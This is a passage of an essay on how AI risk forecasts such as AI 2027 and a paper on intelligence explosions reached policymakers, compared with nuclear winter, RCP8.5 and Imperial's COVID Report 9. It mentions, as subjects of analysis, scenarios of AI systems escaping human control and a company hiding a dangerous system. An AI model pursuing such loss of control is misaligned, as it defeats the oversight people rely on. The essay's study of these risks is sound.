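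The press called AI 2027 both a forecast and a scenario, sometimes in one article. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) uses "forecast" in its headline but refers to a "detailed fictional scenario" in the text. The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo in May. The transcript, Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, carries the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, called the work fiction. That description fits OpenBrain and Agent-4, but not the probabilities in the supplements, which are claims about the real world.

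During the argument over the timelines model, a reader suggested that the team should have added a footnote saying the graphs were for illustration only. Lifland thought this would be too strong because, apart from the graph he had apologised for, the figures came from a model he believed deserved substantial weight. He admitted that the forecast lacked a prominent statement of how much it relied on intuitive choices of parameters, and said he might add a disclaimer. He hesitated because some readers might then dismiss the forecast as useless, though he suspected himself of motivated reasoning.

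AI 2027 therefore combines a scenario with a forecast. An official can use the story to think through what her department would do if a company hid a dangerous system, without believing any of the dates. But she should not call all of AI 2027 an illustration, because one of its authors has declined to call it that.

### Vance in Rome

Vice President JD Vance's interview with Douthat, republished as *JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, was mostly about religion, immigration and the courts. The blogger thezvi quotes the passages on AI at length in *AI #117*.

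Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the podcast. He did not name the paper, but Douthat had published his interview with Kokotajlo days earlier. Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if America paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI.

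One critic of AI 2027 took this answer as proof that the story had failed. The critic argued that so much of the plot concerns a race with a Chinese company that it works as a warning about losing to China and obscures the danger from AI itself. The story does encourage this reading. The Chinese company's AI is never safe, while the American company's may be, so readers can easily equate an American victory with human safety.

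Another reader thought it remarkable that a vice president had treated a pause as conceivable at all, since people in Washington had assumed for a decade that America must beat China in every new technology. thezvi was also fairly encouraged, finding it reasonable to hesitate over pausing alone and taking Vance to be open to a pause if China joined.

Both readings attribute more influence to AI 2027 than the interview can show. If Washington had already been worried about China for a decade, Vance did not need AI 2027 to make him worry. Douthat also brought up the idea of a pause himself, in his question to Vance. To tell whether AI 2027 changed Vance's answer, we would need to know what he would have said a month earlier.

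Some of Vance's other answers suggest that he did not adopt the main claims of AI 2027. In the story, superintelligent systems automate the whole economy within a year or two, but Vance expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and compared AI to cash machines, which had not put bank tellers out of work. He did fear that cybersecurity could collapse "very soon" and that AI could disrupt communications in space. But he spoke at more length about lonely teenagers forming relationships with chatbots, which isn't what the story is about.

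The same concern was still prominent more than a year later. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reports that Vance, in a podcast interview, expressed unease about AI systems that people treat as persons. Axios contrasts his tone with the Trump administration's support for deregulation and new data centres. There is no visible change in policy that AI 2027 could explain, although no interview could rule out that the administration would have pursued this policy with even less hesitation if Vance had never read it.

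### When the dates moved

According to AXRP, the timeline in AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team started writing, meaning the date he thought was as likely to be too early as too late. By the time they published, titotal points out, 2027 was no longer the median for any of the authors. Kokotajlo had moved to 2028, largely because of the team's own model. Lifland's next version, published on the website in June 2025, had medians of 2029 and 2030, but still put the chance of superhuman coders arriving by the end of 2027 at about 25 to 40 per cent.

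Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained when the AI 2027 forecast moved to later dates. He had some reason to, because a title with a year in it looks like a forecast for that year, and people who remember only the title will think the authors have taken back their main claim. His complaint also shows that AI 2027 had reached a second person in the White House, and that the revision damaged its reputation there.

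*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead in April 2026, reversed direction and moved the dates earlier. It estimated that the length of task AI can complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, about the same rate as at the start of the 2025 model. If each doubling had taken 10 per cent less time than the last, the doubling time would have fallen to about 3.3 months after a year. The 4 to 4.5 month estimate therefore slightly favours a constant doubling time, but Chan and colleagues' recent figure of about three months fits a shrinking one better. The measurements are too rough to choose between the curves that the critic and the forecasters had argued over.

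AI 2027 also made predictions for 2025, which its authors have since graded. Two are easy to check. AI 2027 predicted that by the middle of that year AI agents would score 65 per cent on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, and 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. By early August the best scores were about 60 and 75 per cent, so the predictions were fairly close but overestimated the pace of progress. They are weak evidence about whether AI will run its own research in 2027, because forecasts of fast and slow progress are nearly the same over a few months.

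Changing the date does not discredit a story used as an illustration. If it shows how a company could hide a dangerous system from its government, it does so equally well whether it is set in 2027 or 2032. A revision does count against a forecast, but often by less than critics think. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, a sceptic gives 5 per cent, and an official trusts them equally. If no such system arrives by then, she should trust the sceptic only somewhat more, by about 58 to 42, because both forecasters thought this outcome was more likely than not.

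If well-informed people move their median forecast by a year or two in each direction within about a year, nobody knows the date to within a few years, and a policymaker should not make a plan that works only if one date is right.

The flaw that titotal found in the curve is more serious for an illustration than any change of date. In the story, AI progress speeds up because AI does the research. In a large share of the simulated runs, it also speeds up because the forecasters assumed that each doubling would be shorter than the last, whoever did the research. An illustration fails when its effect comes from a different feature than the one readers are told about, and some of the speed-up here did. Lifland's recalculation limits the damage, but a minister who had seen only the story and the graph would not have known about the problem.

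### "Tentative extrapolations"

In September 2026 Chan and colleagues made a more cautious case for taking an intelligence explosion seriously, without telling a story. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Part of the warning therefore came from people at companies that would have to follow the rules the paper proposes. An official might find this reassuring, because companies seldom ask for more supervision, or she might suspect them of advertising how powerful their products are.

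The paper contains one date that a journalist could easily quote on its own. Chan and colleagues write that "some tentative extrapolations of recent trends" suggest that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by the middle of 2028. In an endnote, they explain that this extends METR's recent three-month doubling time to tasks that take an expert several months. The endnote gives no starting point or success rate, and refers readers to AI 2027 for more.

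The missing details make a large difference. If the extrapolation starts in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, a three-month doubling time would raise the horizon to about 7,700 hours, or nearly four working years, after 28 months. A seven-month doubling time would raise it to 192 hours, or little more than a working month. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon starts at roughly 1.2 hours, and a three-month doubling time would raise it to between four and five working months. This last calculation is the closest to what Chan and colleagues wrote, but it still assumes that research projects resemble METR's test tasks.

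The word "tentative" therefore covers uncertainty about the trend, the success rate and the resemblance between test tasks and research. A careful summary could keep that word and still omit other qualifications. In September 2026, the magazine Exame reported on the paper by Chan and colleagues, a group of more than 20 researchers, and mentioned the tentative extrapolations. Its headline, in translation, was *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*. The headline keeps "could" but omits the several earlier events on which Chan and colleagues make loss of control depend, including the automation of most AI research and a resulting intelligence explosion. The word "study" may also lead readers to expect new measurements, whereas the paper mostly assesses other people's evidence and recommends policies.

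Readers of a headline like this will also miss two of the paper's more sober points. Chan and colleagues accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the loop cannot yet sustain itself, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. In another endnote, they accept that it is hard to define an intelligence explosion precisely enough to measure. Officials would therefore need to decide what counts as one before asking their staff to report when it has begun.

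### Evidence of influence

An official may cite the paper after reading only the abstract, and even reading all of it may not change her mind. Showing that the paper changed a decision would require evidence that the decision came after it and matched something specific in it, and that the government would probably have decided otherwise without it.

Chan and colleagues make some recommendations specific enough that one could check whether policymakers adopt them. Besides standard reporting on research automation, they want policymakers to consider placing independent auditors inside certain companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power stations. They argue that existing reporting rules, including laws passed in California and New York in 2025, either do not adequately cover AI systems that companies use internally or do not specify what to report. Those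 laws came before the paper, so an amendment adding the missing measures would be a better sign of its influence.

Even then, the amendment might have another origin. In March 2026, Chan and other researchers had already proposed ways to measure the automation of AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI had also begun to publish some figures voluntarily. A legislator could have taken the idea from the researchers, the companies or her own staff. The evidence would be much more convincing if an early draft of the amendment lacked the measures, a later one included them, and the person who made the change said why.

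## What happened when earlier models reached governments

It is too early to know how governments' use of AI risk models will turn out, but three models from other fields have longer histories. In 1983 five scientists calculated that a nuclear war could freeze much of the northern hemisphere. In 2011 climate researchers published RCP8.5, a pathway of very high greenhouse gas emissions. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated how many people an uncontrolled coronavirus would kill. Each model produced a frightening figure that held only under certain conditions.

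### Smoke in a column of air

Scientists call the nuclear model TTAPS, after the initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and the astronomer Carl Sagan. In the model, nuclear explosions set cities alight, black smoke rises and absorbs sunlight, and the ground below cools. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, divide the process into five links: the course of the war, the fuel that burns, the smoke it gives off, the height the smoke reaches, and its spread around the world. Much of this is multiplication, as in the misuse chain:

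soot in the upper air = fuel burned × share that becomes soot × share that rain does not wash out

The model was one-dimensional, so a single column of air stood in for the whole hemisphere. Smoke could rise and fall in it but could not drift sideways, and no wind brought warmth from the oceans. In the main case, a war of 5,000 megatons, land temperatures fell to about −20°C within a month. They were still below normal after 300 days, where the calculation stopped. (Scouras and colleagues give 300 days as the length of the cold, a small example of how a limit of the calculation can become a finding.)

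The abstract of *Nuclear winter*, the paper in Science, calls the results "necessarily imprecise" but the most probable effects serious. Most people heard about the results before they could read that caveat, because the paper did not come out until 23 December 1983. On 30 October, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, more than 10 million Americans received an issue of Parade with a half-darkened Earth on the cover and a headline asking whether nuclear war would be the end of the world. A two-day conference in Washington followed. Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate* quotes a leader of the campaign for a nuclear freeze, who said that nobody could write off the study as the rhetoric of activists. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), a sceptical account, quotes someone who worked on the announcement and thought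 it had also benefited from luck, because reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada had little to write about after the military restricted coverage.

### Sagan's threshold

Sagan (1983) wrote a separate article for policymakers, *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, which proposed a "crude threshold" of very roughly 500 to 2,000 warheads, above which a war would trigger a climatic catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads.

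The threshold gave officials a quantity they could change, the number of warheads. Sagan argued that a first strike on the other side's missiles and bases would need 2,200 to 4,500 warheads, enough to bring the cold to the attacker's own country even if nobody retaliated. He also argued that missile defences that let through 5 to 30 per cent of warheads would not prevent the catastrophe. He concluded that governments had to cut their arsenals by more than 90 per cent. A cut of exactly 90 per cent would have left 1,800 strategic warheads, near the top of his range for the threshold, and getting below 500 would have required a cut of 97 per cent.

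Sagan acknowledged many of the model's weaknesses. He wrote that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications", and that winds might reduce the cooling by some 30 per cent, for instance from 40°C to 30°C. He left out this correction to provide "a small margin of safety", and also left out some effects that would have made the cold last longer. Leaving out a correction is reasonable when the aim is caution, but the result is no longer a best estimate, and a reader who skipped that page would not have known.

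The threshold was the weakest part of the argument. Sagan put it at about 100 million tonnes of smoke. A standard rule for light passing through an absorbing layer gives a rough check:

share of sunlight that gets through = e^(−τ)

Here τ (tau) is the optical depth, which doubles when the amount of smoke doubles. If each gram of soot blocks five square metres of sunlight, a round figure, and the soot spreads evenly over the northern hemisphere, the rule gives these results when the sun is overhead:

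| Soot in the air | Sunlight that gets through |
|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 91% |
| 25 million tonnes | 61% |
| 50 million tonnes | 38% |
| 100 million tonnes | 14% |
| 200 million tonnes | 2% |

The light fades steadily, with no sudden drop at 100 million tonnes. Temperature might respond more abruptly, but any threshold in warhead numbers would still depend on where the warheads land, because that affects how much soot each one produces. Sagan himself put the threshold at a few hundred explosions over cities, or 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at targets such as missile silos, but a single range was easier to remember than that distinction.

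### Washington and Moscow

Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the secretary of defense to review the science. The Pentagon reported in 1985 that the findings only strengthened existing policy's basic aim of preventing nuclear war. It also warned against relaxing deterrence in the hope that fear of a nuclear winter would restrain Soviet leaders.

Others also found support for what they already wanted. As Scouras and colleagues recount, President Reagan used nuclear winter to justify his missile defence programme, although Sagan had argued that such defences would not help. The Soviet government used nuclear winter to argue against the American idea of a limited nuclear war. The political scientist Leon Goure, who later wrote a report on Soviet nuclear winter research for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, told Congress in 1984 that the only policy lesson in Soviet sources was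 that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that nuclear winter had influenced Soviet military doctrine or civil defence.

Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected the arms reductions of the late 1980s, and they call it particularly speculative to credit nuclear winter with ending the Cold War. Others believe it helped to end the arms race, a view reflected in the title of The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016). The hearings and the Pentagon reviews, which are the clearest official response, show that officials paid attention to the model, but leaders could have cut their arsenals for many other reasons.

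### Milder results and an unsettled argument

In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reassessed nuclear winter using a three-dimensional model that included winds and oceans that kept the land warmer. They found much less severe cooling, closer to a nuclear autumn than a winter. They thought human extinction very unlikely and saw no plausible threshold for severe effects, but they still expected serious harm, including to countries far from the fighting.

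Some readers took the correction as a refutation. Seitz (1986) declared the theory dead in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, which opened with Sagan's own remark that apocalyptic predictions require higher standards of evidence.

People who assumed the same war could still dispute four of the five links in the chain. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for `nuclear winter' studies* (1986), a paper in Nature, reports that published estimates of the smoke's properties were consistent with either comparatively minor or massive effects on the climate.

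In 1990 the original team, Turco, Toon and colleagues, defended the theory in *Climate and Smoke*. They estimated that a full-scale war would cool northern mid-latitudes by an average of 10 to 20°C in summer, and by up to 35°C in some places. They said that predicted effects had changed relatively little because revisions to the inputs had largely cancelled out. For example, some estimates of the available fuel had fallen to between a half and a third of the earliest figures, but the estimated share of fuel that became soot was five to six times as high. A model's result can therefore stay stable even when its inputs contain large errors. The comparison with 1983 is also awkward, because *Climate and Smoke* gives the original projection as an average land cooling of 10 to 25°C, while Sagan, writing for policymakers, had described a drop of 30 or 40°C.

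Research on nuclear winter almost stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when scientists modelled a war between India and Pakistan and found that it would cool the globe by about 1.25°C on average. That is much milder than a nuclear winter, though Sagan had noted that 1°C of cooling would nearly eliminate wheat growing in Canada. The same scientists also used modern tools to model a much larger war, and found 7 to 8°C of cooling that lasted for years.

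The climate effects of the smaller war are still in dispute. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same India–Pakistan war as an earlier study, using the same climate model, but found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagreed about how much fuel the cities contained and how high firestorms would carry the smoke. A third study, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found a larger effect than the Los Alamos study but a shorter one than the first study.

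The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) likewise finds relatively large uncertainty about fires and their emissions, and about how societies would respond. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reports that, at the launch, the National Academies advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes.

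Many simulations assume the disputed step instead of modelling it. A 2026 study from the University of Exeter starts with five million tonnes of soot already in the stratosphere, an amount other researchers have used to make results comparable. In the simulation, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C in the first year, and parts of Russia by up to 5°C. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, reports the assumption accurately for Spanish readers, but a subheading says that Russia and the United States would become "frozen" territories. Anyone who reads only the headings will not learn that the predicted cooling depends on the assumed soot.

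### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

RCP8.5 is one of four Representative Concentration Pathways, which researchers designed as inputs to climate models to cover a wide range of futures. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre, and the other pathways are 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0. Keywan Riahi and colleagues described RCP8.5 in 2011. It assumes a large population, slow income growth, modest technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. The resulting emissions were high even among published scenarios without climate policy.

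The four pathways came with a warning that they were not forecasts. But Riahi and colleagues used the phrase "business as usual" in describing RCP8.5, and many scientists, officials and journalists adopted it as a label. This made a pathway near the top of the range sound like the path the world was already on.

Researchers also had good practical reasons to choose RCP8.5, although these do not make the pathway likely. Its large rise in emissions makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation in the weather, and using the same pathway as earlier studies makes the results easier to compare.

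RCP8.5 spread through official documents, though no single decision followed from it. In Britain, the Met Office ran its most detailed 2018 projections only for this pathway, so planners had no milder projections to compare at that level of detail. In the United States, the government's 2018 National Climate Assessment used RCP8.5 as its higher scenario and RCP4.5 as its lower one. The White House dismissed the assessment as largely based on the most extreme scenario.

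Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters made the best-known scientific criticism in Nature in 2020, in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*. They wrote that reaching RCP8.5 would generally require a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They expected about 3°C of warming under the policies of the time, compared with nearly 5°C under RCP8.5. They wanted researchers to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one and to tell policymakers how probable different pathways were.

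Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1 per cent of the pathway, and that it still best matched stated policies up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were running below the pathway. Another defence is that thawing soils or dying forests could release more carbon than models expect, so a very warm world might not require so much coal. That justifies studying severe warming, but not calling it business as usual. In 2021 the IPCC judged such high emissions unlikely but did not rule them out.

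The label also did political damage. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on scientific standards that named federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. It cited the same objection about coal that Hausfather and Peters had made. They had criticised the label while accepting that climate change was a serious problem, but a government that opposed climate policy could also use their criticism.

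### Half a million deaths if nobody reacted

Imperial College's Report 9, by Neil Ferguson and colleagues, came out on 16 March 2020. It was not a stylised model. It simulated individual people in households, schools and workplaces, with a chance of infection at each contact, using a program originally written for influenza. Its best-known result is about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain, which three numbers nearly reproduce. The simulated epidemic infected 81 per cent of the population, and the team assumed that about 0.9 per cent of infected people would die:

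65 million people × 0.81 × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths

The figure of 510,000 deaths was a baseline for comparing policies. The report states that it applies "in the (unlikely) absence of any control measures" and if people do not change their behaviour by themselves. With partial measures, such as isolating the sick and protecting the old, the model still gave about 250,000 deaths, and demand for intensive care reached eight times what hospitals could provide. These results were more relevant to a government that was already planning partial measures. The report therefore recommended suppression, which meant cutting contacts enough to make the epidemic shrink.

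On the same day, Prime Minister Boris Johnson asked people to avoid all non-essential contact. A week later he ordered a lockdown. The report almost certainly contributed, but officials had seen earlier versions of the estimates and similar results from other teams, and they were watching hospitals in Italy fill up. At the end of March the White House displayed an estimate of 1.5 to 2.2 million American deaths without intervention, and the upper figure matched Report 9's.

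Within ten days, some commentators began to ignore the condition attached to the figure of 500,000 deaths, which assumed that neither the government nor the public would respond. On 25 March, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the lockdown in place, British deaths would probably stay below 20,000. The two figures described different policies, but these commentators announced that he had cut his forecast. The lower figure was a forecast, and it was wrong, because the United Kingdom had recorded more than 40,000 deaths by that summer. The higher figure was never tested, since the government and the public both responded.

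A better criticism is that the baseline was never a realistic alternative to lockdown. People had begun to stay at home before the law required it, so subtracting actual deaths from 510,000 and crediting the difference to the lockdown exaggerates what it achieved. The report called the baseline "unlikely", but politicians defending a lockdown had little reason to repeat that caveat.

Later work supported the main comparison but found faults in the numbers. The team had assumed that each infected person would infect 2.4 others at the start of the epidemic. Ken Rice and colleagues reran the program for the BMJ in 2020 and found that about 3.5 would have fitted the later data better, so the virus was harder to suppress than the report suggested. Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) examined the program's 940 parameters and found that its output was most sensitive to 19 of them. Errors in these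 19 could grow up to threefold in the results. The simulation's detail made it more realistic in some respects, but its results still depended on a few uncertain inputs.

### Which conditions survived

| | Headline figure | Condition | What readers did with the condition | What remains of the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Land at about −20°C | A large war, and enough soot in the upper air | Kept the war, often dropped the soot | Severe cooling after a very large war, but no clear threshold |
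| RCP8.5 | Nearly 5°C by 2100 | No climate policy, and far more coal | Often replaced it with "business as usual" | More emissions bring more warming |
| Report 9 | 510,000 deaths | Nobody reacts | Critics often dropped it after people had reacted | Partial measures would have overwhelmed hospitals |

In each case the broad lesson held up better than the specific number, but in a weaker form than some readers had first heard. Sagan's policy argument held up worst. A milder nuclear winter is still a strong reason to avoid nuclear war, but without a threshold, governments can no longer use it to decide how many warheads to keep. Policy advice that depends on the exact point where a curve turns is likely to fail first when the inputs change.

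Readers seem to remember a model's condition when it is an event they can picture. Hardly anyone thought Sagan was predicting a nuclear war, because "if there is a war" is part of the story. Assumptions about the amount of soot, the growth of coal use and unchanged behaviour are easier to forget, because the story makes sense without them. Three cases cannot establish a rule, and these are famous partly because people argued about them. But if the pattern holds, readers of the 17-month takeoff calculation will remember that it begins once AI does all the research, and forget that it also assumes a particular value of r and enough chips for experiments.

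Report 9 raises a further problem for anyone who warns a government successfully. If officials limited the speed of AI development and no intelligence explosion followed, some critics would call the takeoff models failed forecasts, while supporters would credit the limits with preventing a disaster. Neither side could prove its case from the outcome alone. The modellers could prepare for this by publishing one projection without limits and another with them, since the second could be tested if the limits were adopted.

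### Tested parts

All three older models contained parts that scientists had checked against measurements. The TTAPS team had first used its methods to study dust from volcanoes. Sagan (1983) wrote in Parade that the calculated cooling after major eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. Climate modellers could compare their results with a century of warming. Epidemiologists had long experience of how infections spread through households and schools, and by March 2020 they had early estimates of how deadly the new virus was.

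These checks narrowed the disagreement but did not settle it. The volcanoes tested how particles in the air cool the ground, but not how much soot a burning city produces, which scientists still dispute. Much of the dispute over RCP8.5 concerns how much coal people will burn, not how carbon dioxide warms the planet. The least certain part of Report 9's baseline was how people would behave.

Almost every part of a takeoff model is a guess, as the burning city was in the nuclear winter models, including the scale for software quality and the value of r. Thompson and Schneider could answer a one-dimensional nuclear winter model within three years because atmospheric scientists already had better models based on well-tested physics. A critic of the takeoff equation can build a more detailed model, as Davidson did in 2023, but the added parts will also be mostly guesses. The misuse chain relies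 somewhat less on guesses because researchers can run trials on some of its stages.

Sagan remarked that nobody could verify the long-term effects of nuclear war by experiment. AI researchers can gather some evidence in advance, because AI already does part of the work in AI research and companies can measure how much it speeds them up years before it does all of it. Those measurements would not show what happens after full automation, but they could show that a risk model is wrong about the years before it.
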